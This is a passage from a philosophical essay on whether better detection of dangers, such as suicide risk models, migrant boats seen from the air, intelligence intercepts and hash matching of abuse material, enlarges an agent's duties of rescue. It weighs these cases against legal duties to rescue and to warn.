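The obvious alternative to a knowledge threshold is to weigh probability against cost. Let p be the probability that someone is in danger, B the good that helping would do if they are, and C the cost of helping, including any burden on people who turn out to be safe. The agent ought to help when

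pB > C

or in other words when p is greater than C/B. Suppose a phone call is worth making whenever there is more than one chance in a thousand that the person is in danger. Without a detector, each of the 10 million people has one chance in 10,000, so the agent need not ring anyone. With the crudest detector in the table, it ought to ring all 100,890 people on the list, which means about 112 calls for each person in danger. Its duties therefore begin long before it has knowledge of any particular danger.

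Under the cost rule, the number of duties then falls as the detector improves. The list shrinks to 1,900 names and then to 910, because better inference rules out almost all the false alarms. Perspectivists can say that the agent ought to have made the other calls on its earlier evidence, while objectivists will say that those were only apparent duties. If the detector became perfect, both rules would give a duty to each of the 1,000 people in danger, though the number would have risen to 1,000 under the knowledge rule and fallen from far more under the cost rule.

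The cost rule also allows different responses to the same evidence. Breaking down someone's door is much more intrusive than phoning them, so it might require a probability of at least 50 per cent. With the middle detector, the agent would then have to phone the people on its list but should not break down their doors.

Thomson's account of saying "I know" helps explain why a warning requires so little certainty. Someone who says it invites the listener to rely on their word. The more the listener would lose by relying on a false claim, compared with ignoring a true one, the surer the speaker ought to be. Sam would lose little by checking a good pen, but he might die if he ignored a warning about a dud. Uma doesn't have to claim knowledge anyway, because she can tell him that his pen is probably a dud.

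In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) defends doing what has the best expected result for everybody. He argues that it is fine to act in one individual's expected interests, and that many such acts can together make up an act towards a whole group. This supports a permission to act on probabilities more directly than a duty to do so. However, the expected-value logic that Cignarale applied to the drug case does turn such calculations into obligations.

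On a rule of this kind, knowledge no longer has a special role. Ignorance lowers the probability that goes into the calculation but doesn't cancel the duty. The rule also applies to the decision whether to run the detector. If running it takes few resources and would find 900 people in danger, the agent ought to run it, which amounts to a duty to watch. Anyone who accepts the cost rule but denies that there is a duty to look for people in danger must restrict the rule to evidence the agent already has.

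### From "someone here" to "this person"

If Uma knows only that about forty of the pharmacy's customers are in trouble, the forty are statistical victims, because she cannot tell who they are. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (Daniels 2012) contrasts someone lying injured in a wrecked car on a street corner with the person who, judging by traffic records, will have a similar crash tomorrow. People tend to feel a stronger obligation to the one in the car. Daniels at first thought this preference could have no moral force, but came to believe that reasonable people can disagree about it.

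Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, examines the main arguments using a case with five women in danger. Without help, Alice and one of the other four will die, but nobody can tell which of the four. A rescuer can save Alice or the unknown woman, but not both. Daniels sees the concentration of risk on Alice as a reason to save her, because she is certain to die without help while each of the others has a 75 per cent chance of surviving. One objection is that a woman who dies is hardly better off for having had a good chance of living. Żuradzki adds that Daniels's reason can also count against the identified person. If all five would die without help, and the rescuer could save either Alice or one of the others at random, sharing out the chances fairly would favour the other four.

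Hare's *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012) starts from the idea that someone who ignores an S.O.S. wrongs the particular person who sent it. As Żuradzki explains the argument, it applies to a choice between saving Alice and protecting four women, one of whom would otherwise die, when there is no fact about which one. Protecting the four then saves nobody in particular, but raises each woman's chance of survival from 75 to 100 per cent. Hare thinks that, other things being equal, doing something very good for one person is better than doing something quite good for each of four. Preventive medicine may often produce cases like this, since after a mass vaccination there may be no fact about who would have died without it.

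No amount of inference can identify such people, because there is nothing to find out. Uma's forty customers, by contrast, are already in trouble, and she lacks only their names. To reach them all without names, she would have to ring all 40,000 customers, which is a thousand calls for each person in trouble instead of one. So identification can make premise 4, that the agent can often help while bearing only a modest burden, true where it was false, even if a victim's identity has no moral importance in itself.

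Some philosophers think that identification also changes people's claims directly. Żuradzki illustrates Johann Frick's version of this view with a disease that will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second protects most children completely but fails for about 1,000 carriers of a rare gene, who will die. If nobody can tell who the carriers are, every child has reason to prefer the second vaccine, because a one in a thousand risk of death seems better than certain paralysis of a leg. If a simple, free test would identify the carriers, they would have an overwhelming objection to the second vaccine, and doctors should use the first. Inventing the test would therefore change what the doctors ought to do, even though the same children carry the gene.

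Żuradzki objects that the right decision could then depend on whether the decision-maker was inclined to find out who the victims were. The philosopher Francis argues that views of this type implausibly favour identified people over statistical victims. If Frick is right, however, working out who is in danger strengthens those people's claims on the agent, which would give the agent another motive not to find out.

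### The accuracy of suicide prediction

Researchers have tested predictions of suicide more thoroughly than predictions of most other dangers. Over the past fifty years they have developed many scales that sort patients into high and low risk, generally with poor results. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records and concluded that the algorithms were no better than the older scales. In the studies that followed patients over time, the algorithms flagged about 45 per cent of those who died by suicide and 5 per cent of those who did not. Because suicide is rare, only about 6 per cent of the people they flagged died by suicide.

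They also calculated how one algorithm would perform in different groups, assuming it was ten times as likely to flag a person who would go on to harm themselves as one who would not. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, roughly one flag in a thousand would be correct. Among people leaving hospital after self-harm, 16 per cent of whom harm themselves again within a year, roughly two flags in three would be correct.

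*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was more favourable. It reviewed 167 models and identified five that performed well on new groups of people. But researchers had tested only 8 per cent of the models this way, and every study that developed a model had a high risk of bias.

Some results from 2026 look much better, partly because suicide attempts and deaths were common among the patients studied. *AI Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Adult Patients* (Peña-Gómez, Fradera and colleagues, 2026) used past records of 32,661 mental health patients at a hospital in Catalonia, 8.5 per cent of whom had attempted or died by suicide. The best model found 86 per cent of these cases, and 58 per cent of the patients it flagged were true cases. With the same error rates in a population where one person in 10,000 was a true case, only about one flagged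 person in 700 would be a true case.

*A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* describes a model that flagged a tenth of a group of young patients with depression. Twenty per cent of the flagged patients attempted suicide, compared with 3.6 per cent of the rest. But because the unflagged group was nine times as large, it included most of the patients who attempted suicide. Language models may improve on such results because they can interpret clinical notes in context. In *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, which used the notes of US veterans, they matched or outperformed simpler text methods in several clinical settings.

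A prediction can be useful while falling far short of knowledge, as the suicide risk models that Yu and colleagues published in November 2026 show. They used Swedish records of about 48,000 people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and 62,000 with bipolar disorder, and tested the models in Finland. If clinicians assessed everyone with an estimated risk of at least 5 per cent, they would see about 11 people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, or about 50 with bipolar disorder, for each one who died by suicide within a year. The models overestimate the higher risks, so Yu and colleagues support capping the estimates at 5 per cent, which would keep every patient's estimate far below a 95 per cent threshold.

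Yu and colleagues then compared using the models with helping every patient and helping none, weighing the benefit of reaching people at risk against the burden of unnecessary help. This is close to the rule that weighs the probability of danger against the burden of acting. The models did better than either alternative when even a low risk was enough to justify help. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest using them to offer more frequent follow-up and better safety planning, which place only a small burden on a patient who turns out to be safe. Nobody has yet shown that the new models improve patients' outcomes.

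Spittal and colleagues would rather not sort patients by risk, because algorithms miss more than half of those who later die by suicide. They want hospitals to assess the needs of everyone treated for self-harm and offer them all effective aftercare. Since 16 per cent of these patients will harm themselves again within a year, a hospital has good reason to help all of them, even without knowing which ones will.

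## What limits the duties that follow from known dangers

A hospital can offer aftercare to everyone it treats for self-harm only if it has enough staff. Premise 4 of the growth argument is that an agent can often avert the dangers it learns of with modest sacrifice. This assumes that the agent has that kind of capacity, that nobody else should be helping instead, that the agent is free to use what it knows, and that its help will not make things worse.

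### Time to help

The agent described earlier, with data on 10 million people, knew of 900 people in danger when it used its best detector. If it can do something useful for only 600 of them, and each needs two hours of its staff's time, then staff with 300 hours to spare can help 150 people. If each case took six minutes, they could help all 600 in 60 hours.

Now suppose the agent acquires data on another 10 million people and learns of 900 more dangers, two-thirds of which it could again avert. At two hours a case, the staff still help 150 people. At six minutes, they help 1,200 in 120 hours. In general, an agent that knows of K dangers, can avert a share s of them, and has H hours for cases that take t hours each can help

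min(sK, H/t)

people, meaning whichever of the two numbers is smaller. With two-hour cases the agent runs out of time once it knows of 225 dangers, and learning of more does not lead to more rescues. With six-minute cases it runs out at 4,500. So the capacity to help, more than knowledge, can be what limits an agent's duties. An agent whose help is slow can truthfully say that it was already doing all it could. An agent whose help is quick loses that excuse.

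The slow agent leaves 450 people without help. According to *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, a rescuer who can save either of two victims but not both fulfils his duty by saving one. He does not wrong the other, although he would have wronged both by doing nothing. On this account, the slow agent wrongs none of the 450, provided it spends its hours helping the others and does not choose between people on grounds such as race.

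The agent may still have reasons to prefer some cases. Suppose half of the 600 take one hour each and the other half take three. If the staff start with the short cases, they can help 300 people instead of about 150. Bauhn (2011), in *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue*, holds that a rescuer should save the larger of two groups if both depend on him equally and he has no special relationship with either. More knowledge can therefore improve the agent's choice of whom to help even when it cannot increase the hours available.

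The 300 hours are partly the agent's choice. According to *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, a rescuer who handcuffs himself to a tree so that he cannot be expected to swim has done wrong. An agent that cut its staff's hours because it was learning of too many dangers would be doing something similar. Whether the agent must hire more staff is less clear and depends largely on the cost. The article suggests that people may have a responsibility to learn basic skills such as first aid, but leaves open how far they must prepare for rescues.

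### Small sacrifices that add up

For a single rescue, Bauhn sets the limit at the total and permanent loss of an ability that people need in order to act at all, such as sight or the use of their limbs. Nobody has to accept such a loss to save a stranger, but people do have to accept limited and temporary losses. An opera singer must save a drowning man even if she catches a cold and cannot perform for a while. A phone call or two hours of work falls far below this limit, but the difficulty is that there are 600 cases.

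Koltonski's *But I've Got My Own Life to Live* draws on the philosopher Garrett Cullity to describe two ways of counting the sacrifices involved in helping others. On what Cullity calls the iterative approach, the agent considers each person in turn and asks only whether helping that person would require too great an additional sacrifice. What the agent has already done for others is irrelevant, because the thousand-and-first person needs help as badly as the first did. The other approach limits the total sacrifice. Cullity imagines a "nightmare scenario" in which he keeps meeting a practically unlimited number of people whose lives he could easily save. He thinks he could permissibly save lives in the mornings and have a life of his own in the afternoons.

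If one person had to deal with the 600 two-hour cases, the iterative approach would require 1,200 hours of work, or thirty 40-hour weeks. A 300-hour cap would let her stop after 150 cases. If each case took six minutes, both approaches would require her to handle all 600, which would take 60 hours, and they would differ only after she had helped 3,000 people. Faster ways of helping therefore delay the dispute about caps but don't settle it.

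Singer limits the duty only at the point where the rescuer would have to sacrifice something comparable to what she prevents. He accepts that, given the suffering in the world, people ought to work full time to relieve it, though he makes some allowance for those whom overwork would make less effective. He thinks people's reluctance to believe this counts against ordinary standards, not against his argument.

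The philosopher Theron Pummer describes a hard case for caps in a post for Oxford University Press (2022). Someone tells a drowning stranger that they already give so much time and money to charity that they refuse to make the small extra sacrifice needed to save him. Most people think this differs morally from refusing to give more to charity, and Pummer asks whether that intuition can be rationally defended. His book *The Rules of Rescue* defends significant permissions not to spend our lives helping, according to the University of St Andrews' *Theron Pummer's book—The Rules of Rescue—is officially out*. The book relies heavily on such intuitions. According to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *The Rules of Rescue*, its explanations are of limited value to readers who do not share them.

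Pummer's case is a problem for anyone who accepts premise 3, that an inferred danger triggers a duty just as a seen one does. If that is right, a customer on Uma's pharmacy list has the same kind of claim on her as the stranger in the water. If the stranger's claim overrides the cap, the customer's should too, and the cap no longer limits anything. Anyone who wants to keep the cap for customers on the list must either apply it to people drowning in plain view as well, as Cullity does in his nightmare scenario, or find a difference between the two claims after all.

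Cullity also argues that the uncapped duty undermines ordinary kindness. If the members of a long-parted family ought to spend all their time saving lives, it would be wrong of them to enjoy a reunion, and nobody could have a duty to help them do something wrong. Yet it seems wrong to refuse a small effort that would reunite them. Koltonski replies that one can help people by changing what is wrong for them to do. Suppose you are about to ruin your suit by saving someone, and I save him instead. I have helped him, and I have also helped you keep your suit clean, which would have been wrong of you a moment earlier. In the same way, the family's interest in being together can be a reason to bring about a world in which fewer people need rescuing.

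Like those who favour a cap on duties of aid, Koltonski believes that people are entitled to live their own lives, but he thinks this entitlement may not reduce the duty. When duties of aid take over someone's life, he argues, the institutions that left so many people in need have wronged her as well as them. He compares her with a soldier who has to leave his home and family to defend his country against an invasion. The invader has wronged the soldier by putting him in that position, even before any fighting, but he still has a duty to defend his country. Koltonski's other example is a 20-year-old who suddenly has to look after a disabled sibling. Where there are few social services, she may have to give up her education for a dull job that pays for the care. In a generous welfare state, she might only have to make sure that her sibling receives it.

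If Uma's list came to fill all her evenings, Koltonski's account would give her a legitimate complaint against the town for not providing a service to do the work, but she would still not be permitted to stop. This is little help to Uma, but it explains how a duty can be both real and unfairly burdensome, and it directs attention to the people who could lighten the burden. Koltonski also says that most of us manage to live our own lives only by keeping distant emergencies out of mind, which is much harder for Uma when a detector puts names and telephone numbers on her screen.

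Neither version of the entitlement protects a large company very well. Its employees have lives of their own, but it can hire more people so that nobody has to work longer hours. It mainly sacrifices money. At $40 an hour, 60 hours would cost $2,400 and 1,200 hours would cost $48,000. The larger sum might ruin a village pharmacy but not a national chain. A company could still justify a cap by pointing to what it owes its staff, customers or creditors, but it would have to show that helping threatened them.

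### Other people who could help

Many of the 600 may have relatives, doctors or neighbours who could help them. Bauhn thinks such people often have a duty to help before a stranger does. If a child is drowning and her parents, a lifeguard and the person who pushed her in are all standing at the pond, each of them has a special duty to save her that a passer-by lacks. But if they can't or won't act, the passer-by has to go in, because his help is now necessary. An agent that has worked out a danger from records nobody else can read will often be in that position from the start, because the people who ought to help don't know they are needed.

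When several equally placed people know of a danger, it is less clear what each must do. Singer rejects the argument that because £5 from everyone would have been enough for the Bengal refugees, he need give only £5. That would follow only if everyone else actually gave £5. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* gives more weight to fair shares. It holds that a duty to rescue that falls on several people belongs first to the group, which must divide the work fairly. Each member then has a duty of justice, which others may enforce, to do their share.

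Suppose five people could each save one of five swimmers, and four of the people walk away. According to the article, the fifth has a duty of justice to save one swimmer. He has a very strong reason to save the others if the burden on him is not excessive, and he may have a humanitarian duty to do so, but nobody may force him. If he doesn't save them, only the four who left have wronged those swimmers. The article compares this case to one in which two unrelated people borrow a car together and accidentally damage it. If one refuses to pay his half of the repair, the other does not then owe the whole bill.

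Bauhn disagrees. He thinks the duty is limited by the burden on the rescuer, not the fairness of his share, so someone who can save all five with little burden must do so. If five companies each knew of our 600 people, a fair share would be 120 cases. If the other four did nothing, Bauhn would require the fifth to help all 600, at six minutes each. On the article's view, justice would require the fifth to help 120, and helping the other 480 would be at most a humanitarian duty. The difference affects who may complain and who may compel, but on either view the fifth company would have a poor excuse for stopping at 120 when the rest would take two working weeks at most.

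### The Genovese murder

People who could help often don't know what the others are doing. According to Pacuit and colleagues, this is why Kitty Genovese's neighbours had an obligation as a group, but not individually, on the night she was murdered. Every best way the night could have gone included a call to the police, but any of the neighbours could have made it. Each neighbour therefore knew that someone should call without knowing that he or she should. One of them, Mrs Koshkin, stopped her husband from calling because, she said, there must have been 30 calls already. Pacuit and colleagues contrast this with a child who starts crying in a waiting room while her mother is away. Everyone can see that nobody is comforting her, so someone usually does.

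The murder itself is a poor example, because the familiar story of 38 silent witnesses is largely untrue. In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) examined the trial transcripts and other legal documents. Only three of the witnesses who testified had seen Genovese and her attacker together, and none of them reported seeing the stabbing. One shouted and frightened the man off. Genovese then walked round the corner of the building, out of their sight, and he attacked her again in a stairwell that only a few people could have seen into. A former police officer, who was 15 at the time, swore that his father had called the police after the first attack. Another neighbour rang the police and ran to Genovese's side. SBS reports that the *New York Times*, which started the story, later wrote in its obituary of the killer that its article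 had "grossly exaggerated" the number of witnesses and what they had perceived.

These corrections change the explanation for the neighbours' inaction. One witness saw two people standing close together, apparently not fighting, and went back to bed. She did not call because she did not know there was an emergency, not because she expected somebody else to call. Most of the neighbours may never have met the knowledge condition. Manning and colleagues stress that the research the story inspired does not depend on it. Experiments have repeatedly found that people are more likely to help when alone than when others are present.

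Better information can remove this limit too. An agent with access to the emergency service's log can check whether anyone has called, and if nobody has, it can't excuse inaction by assuming that somebody did. A similar Vermont law, in force since 1968 and set out in the Vermont General Assembly's *Emergency medical care*, requires anyone who knows that another person is exposed to grave physical harm to give reasonable assistance, unless others are already providing it. The mere presence of people who could help is no excuse. The maximum fine for wilfully breaking the law is $100.

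### Information given in confidence

Vermont's law also excuses people from helping when it would put them in danger or interfere with "important duties owed to others". The statute doesn't list those duties, but keeping a secret could be one of them. Singer's principle has a similar exception, since it doesn't require anyone to prevent harm by doing something wrong in itself. An agent might therefore know of a danger and be able to avert it, yet have no right to use the information.

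An agent should sometimes act on information it had no right to obtain. Suppose a burglar breaks into a house and finds an old man unconscious on the floor. The burglar had no right to be there or to see him, but he plainly ought to call an ambulance. Breaking in was wrong, and leaving the man to die would be a second wrong. Likewise, a company that reads messages it should have left alone does not undo that wrong by ignoring a cry for help it finds in them. People who worry that rescues will become an excuse for snooping can punish the snooping and still want the company to get help.

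A promise of secrecy is a stronger reason for holding back, because people may have revealed the danger only on that condition. Suppose 100 people a year tell a confidential helpline that they are in serious danger, and its volunteers help 60 of them just by talking. If the helpline began alerting relatives or the police every time, it might help 80 in every 100. But if half the callers then stopped ringing, it would hear from only 50 people and help 40. The helpline would then help 20 fewer people a year, even though each alert might look justified on its own. An agent that infers dangers from old purchase records has less reason to worry about this, since nobody confided in it, though customers may start paying in cash once they learn how it uses the records.

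Even a promise of secrecy seldom rules out every response. When Uma notices from the pharmacy's accounts that Sam has not collected his insulin, she can ring him. She would be using the information in a way customers may not have expected, but she would not be revealing anything about Sam to anyone else, as she would if she rang his employer. Confidentiality therefore often limits how an agent may help and whom it may tell, without removing the duty to help. It conflicts more sharply with rescue when the person who confided in the agent poses a danger to somebody else. Laws that require certain professionals to report what they learn settle some of these conflicts in advance.

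### Help that does harm

Some ways of helping can injure people, including people who were never in danger. Suppose the police visit everyone on the agent's list, and one visit in a hundred ends with somebody hurt. The best detector sends the police to only about ten safe people, so probably none of those visits will injure anyone, but a detector that produces 1,000 false alarms will lead to about ten injuries. This harm grows with the number of interventions, as the hours do, and an agent that looks at one case at a time may overlook it.

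Under Singer's principle, an agent need not act if acting would cause something comparably bad, so it can weigh the injuries against the lives saved. Pummer's view is stricter because it includes robust constraints against helping in ways that involve harming, lying or stealing. If lying to frightened people about their test results would get more of them to hospital, saving lives and doing no comparable damage, someone who only weighed outcomes would recommend the lie, but Pummer's constraints would still count against it.

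Rules about how to intervene can reduce the risk without forbidding people to help. Under a separate provision of Vermont law, a person who breaks into a car to save a child can avoid civil liability for the damage. The rescuer must first find that the car is locked or that the child has no other reasonable way out, believe reasonably and in good faith that the child is in imminent danger, and notify the police, the fire service or a 911 operator. Afterwards, the rescuer must stay with the child until help arrives. Most of these steps take little time, and they make it less likely that someone breaks a window unnecessarily or leaves the child worse off.

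### Telling someone better placed

The easiest way to help is to tell someone who can help better, as in the duty to notify the emergency services before breaking the window. When Rebecca, the nurse in Pacuit and colleagues' allergy example, knows that Uma is about to inject the wrong drug, she is obliged to tell Uma and suggest the other drug. A bystander who can't swim fulfils much of his duty by shouting for the lifeguard.

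Telling someone else about the danger can turn a two-hour case into a six-minute one. Our agent's staff may lack the time or training to visit 600 people, but they could pass all the names to an ambulance service in 60 hours. This also partly addresses the worry about harm, since paramedics know better than bookkeepers how to enter a stranger's home. It does less to protect confidentiality, because the agent has to share what it knows, though it can limit the message to a name, an address and the kind of danger.

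But the ambulance service has limited hours too. If it can take only 200 extra cases, the other 400 messages will not bring anyone help, and they may delay crews from reaching people who called for themselves. The agent has no duty to send names that nobody can act on, just as Ann would have no duty to tell Uma about her father if Uma were going to ignore the news. It would do better to spend 20 hours sending the 200 most urgent cases and its other 280 hours on 140 of the rest.

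Someone who passes on a warning may still have a duty to act. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* describes a person on a beach who alerts the lifeguard to a struggling bather, and the lifeguard replies that he will help after finishing his beer and sandwich. Saving the bather is still the lifeguard's job, and he will owe compensation for any costs the other person incurs, but the person who raised the alarm now has a humanitarian duty to swim out. An agent that can see from the ambulance log that nobody has set off is in much the same position, except that it may have 200 people in danger to consider.

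## What happened to existing duties when detection improved

Some duties have depended on knowledge for decades, and in that time the people and organisations bound by them have become much better at finding things out. If the growth argument is right, these duties should have grown even where nobody rewrote them. Legal and professional rules do not settle what morality requires, but their history shows how institutions respond when they learn of more dangers. Institutions can accept the extra duties or change what triggers them.

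### Rescue at sea

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) requires any ship's master who is able to help to go and do so "on receiving information from any source that persons are in distress at sea". The quotation is from the current wording, as reproduced by the British boating association RYA.

The trigger for the duty to rescue at sea used to be narrower. The 1970s version, which appears in acts.co.za's online copy of South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*, required the master to receive a signal that a ship, an aircraft or one of their survival craft was in distress. A later version, reproduced in the Nippon Foundation's *Distress messages*, still required a signal but applied to "persons" in distress, whatever they were floating on. In 2004, as Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency records, governments changed "signal" to "information", so the duty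 no longer depends on a signal such as a flare and can be triggered by a phone call from a passenger's brother on land.

The 2004 amendments, which widened the trigger, were a response to the *Tampa* dispute rather than to better detection. In 2001 Australia refused to let the *Tampa*, a Norwegian freighter, land more than 400 people it had rescued, and the amendments dealt mainly with where rescued people should go. The new wording still makes detection matter more, because what a satellite or drone finds can now trigger the duty when it reaches a ship's master as information.

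It is less clear whether the duty applies when a master only infers distress. Suppose his radar shows a small boat stop and begin to drift in heavy seas, and he concludes that its engine has failed. A strict reader could say that he has received only a radar echo, since nobody has told him that anyone is in distress, but that would be a poor excuse for sailing on if his conclusion was right.

SOLAS gives ships a very limited duty to watch. They must keep a radio watch for distress calls but need not patrol for people in trouble. The duty to go and help is limited too. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not require a master to put the ship, its crew or its passengers in serious danger, as Britain's Cranston Inquiry (2025) into deaths in the English Channel sets out. SOLAS has also long allowed a master to stay away if going would be unreasonable or unnecessary, provided he writes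 the reason in the logbook.

Coastal authorities have a wider duty. The international convention on maritime search and rescue requires countries to help develop rescue services, and requires the responsible authorities to take urgent steps when they learn that someone "is, or appears to be, in distress at sea" (IFRC, 2020). "Appears to be" covers some inferences. But the convention's definition of the distress phase of an emergency requires "a reasonable certainty" of grave and imminent danger (Admiralty and Maritime Law Guide). Two earlier phases cover less certain cases, in which the authorities make enquiries and alert rescue crews. The convention therefore requires different responses at different levels of certainty, much as the rule that weighs probability against cost would.

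### Boats seen from the air

The difference between "appears to be" and "reasonable certainty" matters a great deal in the Mediterranean, where Frontex, the European Union's border agency, flies planes and drones and often finds overcrowded migrant boats that have not called for help. Rescue organisations and many lawyers argue that such a boat is in distress from the moment anyone sees it, because it is unseaworthy, carries too few life jackets and has no trained crew. On this view, every sighting triggers the duty. But authorities have often treated a boat that is still moving under its own power as a matter for the border police until something goes wrong.

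On the night of 25 February 2023, a Frontex plane spotted a crowded boat about 40 nautical miles off southern Italy. Its thermal camera picked up signs of many people below deck. Frontex passed the sighting to the Italian authorities but reported no signs of distress. Italy sent police boats, which turned back in bad weather, but did not launch a rescue. Early the next morning the boat broke up close to shore near Cutro, and at least 94 people died.

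The authorities had some information. The dispute is about what they should have inferred from it, given the weather forecast and the number of people on board. A 2014 EU regulation favours a broad inference in operations that Frontex coordinates. It requires crews to consider the condition of the boat, the number of people relative to its size, the safety equipment and the weather, as well as any request for help.

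In March 2019 the EU also withdrew the ships from Operation Sophia, its naval mission off Libya, after Italy objected to taking in the people they rescued, but it kept the mission's planes. The mission could still find boats in trouble, but it no longer had ships whose masters would have to go to their aid. The growth argument's fourth premise is that an agent can often avert the dangers it learns of. European governments made this less true while continuing their surveillance.

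### Threats that intelligence agencies come across

Intelligence agencies may be the closest existing match for the agent in the growth argument, since they collect vast amounts of information for their own purposes and sometimes discover that a stranger is in danger. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 191 has governed such cases since July 2015. According to FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015), it applies when an agency "collects or acquires" credible and specific information about an "impending" threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. The agency must warn the intended victim, who need not be American, or the people responsible for protecting them.

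The Federation of American Scientists found no statute or court ruling that had imposed this duty on the agencies, which seem to have accepted it voluntarily. They were giving such warnings long before the directive. In 1995, a CIA team in northern Iraq, claiming to be from the State Department, warned an American missionary that Iranian forces planned to kill him.

Indirect information can trigger a duty to warn. Just Security's *Duty to Warn* gives the definitions used by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. A threat is specific if the information "identifies or suggests" a possible target, time or place, and credible if it is "accurate in general terms". A threat can be impending even if it is months away. In borderline cases, agencies should lean towards warning.

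The directive also has large exceptions. An agency need not warn someone who already knows of the threat, or someone it reasonably believes to be a terrorist or a drug trafficker. It can withhold a warning that would unduly endanger its staff, sources or methods, although sending the warning anonymously may avoid that danger.

The directive doesn't require an agency to look for people under threat, but the words "collects or acquires" can be read to create a duty to warn before anyone at the agency knows of the threat. If the NSA records a call in which two men plan a murder, and nobody listens to it for a year, the agency has collected the information. Read literally, the directive gives it a duty to warn, though no one there can do so. Better analysis makes this problem more pressing, because if software transcribes and summarises every call on the day it is recorded, the agency will have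 far more threats it can act on, under the same wording.

### The Khashoggi case

On 2 October 2018 Saudi agents murdered Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist who lived in the United States, inside the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. News organisations reported that US intelligence had earlier intercepted Saudi officials discussing a plan to capture him. A former senior intelligence official told the *Washington Post* that such a plan could have meant an arrest, so it would not have triggered the duty to warn unless the intercept also suggested violence. An article in *Just Security* calls this reading of the duty too narrow. The directive defines kidnapping as taking someone by force or the threat of force, and it favours warning in doubtful cases.

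The UN investigator Agnès Callamard was more cautious about what the agencies knew. In the UN Human Rights Council's *Investigation of, accountability for and prevention of intentional State killings* (2019), she found insufficient evidence that the United States "knew, or ought to have known" of a real and imminent threat to Khashoggi's life. She had obtained no credible evidence that it had intercepted the Saudi Crown Prince's communications, or that anyone had assessed such intercepts before the murder. Her standard includes constructive knowledge, which the directive's wording does not mention, so an agency could be at fault for leaving an obvious warning in its files. She still distinguished between intercepting a message, which allows an agency to reach a conclusion, and assessing it, which is how the agency reaches one.

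The Knight First Amendment Institute and the Committee to Protect Journalists asked four intelligence agencies for records about their duty to warn Khashoggi. The agencies refused to confirm or deny that they had any. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2021), in an opinion by Judge Katsas. The court reasoned that confirming the records existed would show that an agency had been able to learn of the plot against him in advance, while denying it would reveal a "blind spot". The agencies also could not confirm having records in some cases and stay silent in others, because adversaries would soon work out that silence meant there were none.

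The State Department's spokesman had already said publicly that the United States had no advance knowledge of Khashoggi's disappearance. Katsas held that this did not bind the intelligence agencies, because one department cannot officially disclose what another knows. The court would not treat a statement about "the United States" as one about the CIA.

The court did not decide whether any agency had known of the threat or had failed in its duty. Human Rights Watch (2020), which supported the request for records, argued that such secrecy makes it impossible for courts and the public to check whether the government is meeting its duty to warn. This difficulty is a serious weakness in any duty that depends on private knowledge. A ship's master who ignores a distress message has to record why, but an intelligence agency can keep secret whether it knew of a threat at all. The lawsuit produced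 about 20 documents on how the agencies apply the directive, according to the Knight Institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"*, but the CIA blacked out much of its policy.

Practice may have changed after Khashoggi's murder. In April 2019 Norwegian police, reportedly acting on information from the CIA, took Iyad El-Baghdadi, a critic of the Saudi government, to a secure location and told him he was under threat. Authorities in Canada and the United States warned two more of Khashoggi's colleagues at about the same time. Just Security suggests that the outcry over his death may have made the agencies take the duty more seriously. If so, they gave more warnings because of public criticism rather than because they had learned of more threats.

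The directive's trigger has stayed the same, and FAS lists no amendment since 2015. In December 2025, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) added a procedure. An agency that warns an American inside the United States must now immediately tell the FBI's director, and the FBI must keep a record, according to PolicyRisk's *Requirements with Respect to Duty to Warn Former Senior Officials*. Congress was responding to Iranian plots against former officials and wanted agencies to pass on threats faster, but it did not require them to search for more threats.

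### Child abuse material on online services

US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material on their services once they have actual knowledge of it. The statute, section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, covers facts or circumstances from which an offence is apparent, so a company may have to report without having seen the abuse happen or identified the child. The statute expressly does not require companies to monitor their users or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for such material. Congress had a constitutional reason to leave searching voluntary, because courts might treat companies compelled to search as agents of the government, which generally needs a warrant to read private messages.

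Companies send their reports to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, has run since 1998. The table gives the number of reports it received, in millions.

| 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.0 | 21.8 | 29.4 | 32.1 | 36.2 | 20.5 | 21.3 |

By March 2026 the number of reports since 1998 had passed 226 million, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Nearly four-fifths of them came in the seven years in the table.

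Automated matching made much of this growth possible. A program turns an image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. According to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the list of hashes that NCMEC shares with companies held more than 12.1 million entries by the end of 2025, and 78 companies had chosen to use it. NCMEC's analysts look at a file at least three times before adding its hash, so a match gives a company very good evidence of what a file shows, even if no employee has opened it.

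Matching finds the same pictures again and again, so the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of children in danger. Just under half of the 29.4 million images companies reported in 2025 were unique, as were 28 per cent of the videos. Pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports over 20 years. NCMEC marked about 53,000 of the 2025 reports, roughly one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

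All US providers have the same duty to report, but they report very different amounts. More than 2,000 companies, some of them foreign, have registered to report, but only about 300 sent any reports in 2025, and five of those sent over three-quarters of the total. Size explains part of the difference, since companies with more users come across more abuse. But a company that checks every upload against known abuse material will also learn of far more than an equally large company that waits for complaints.

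### Why the number of reports fell

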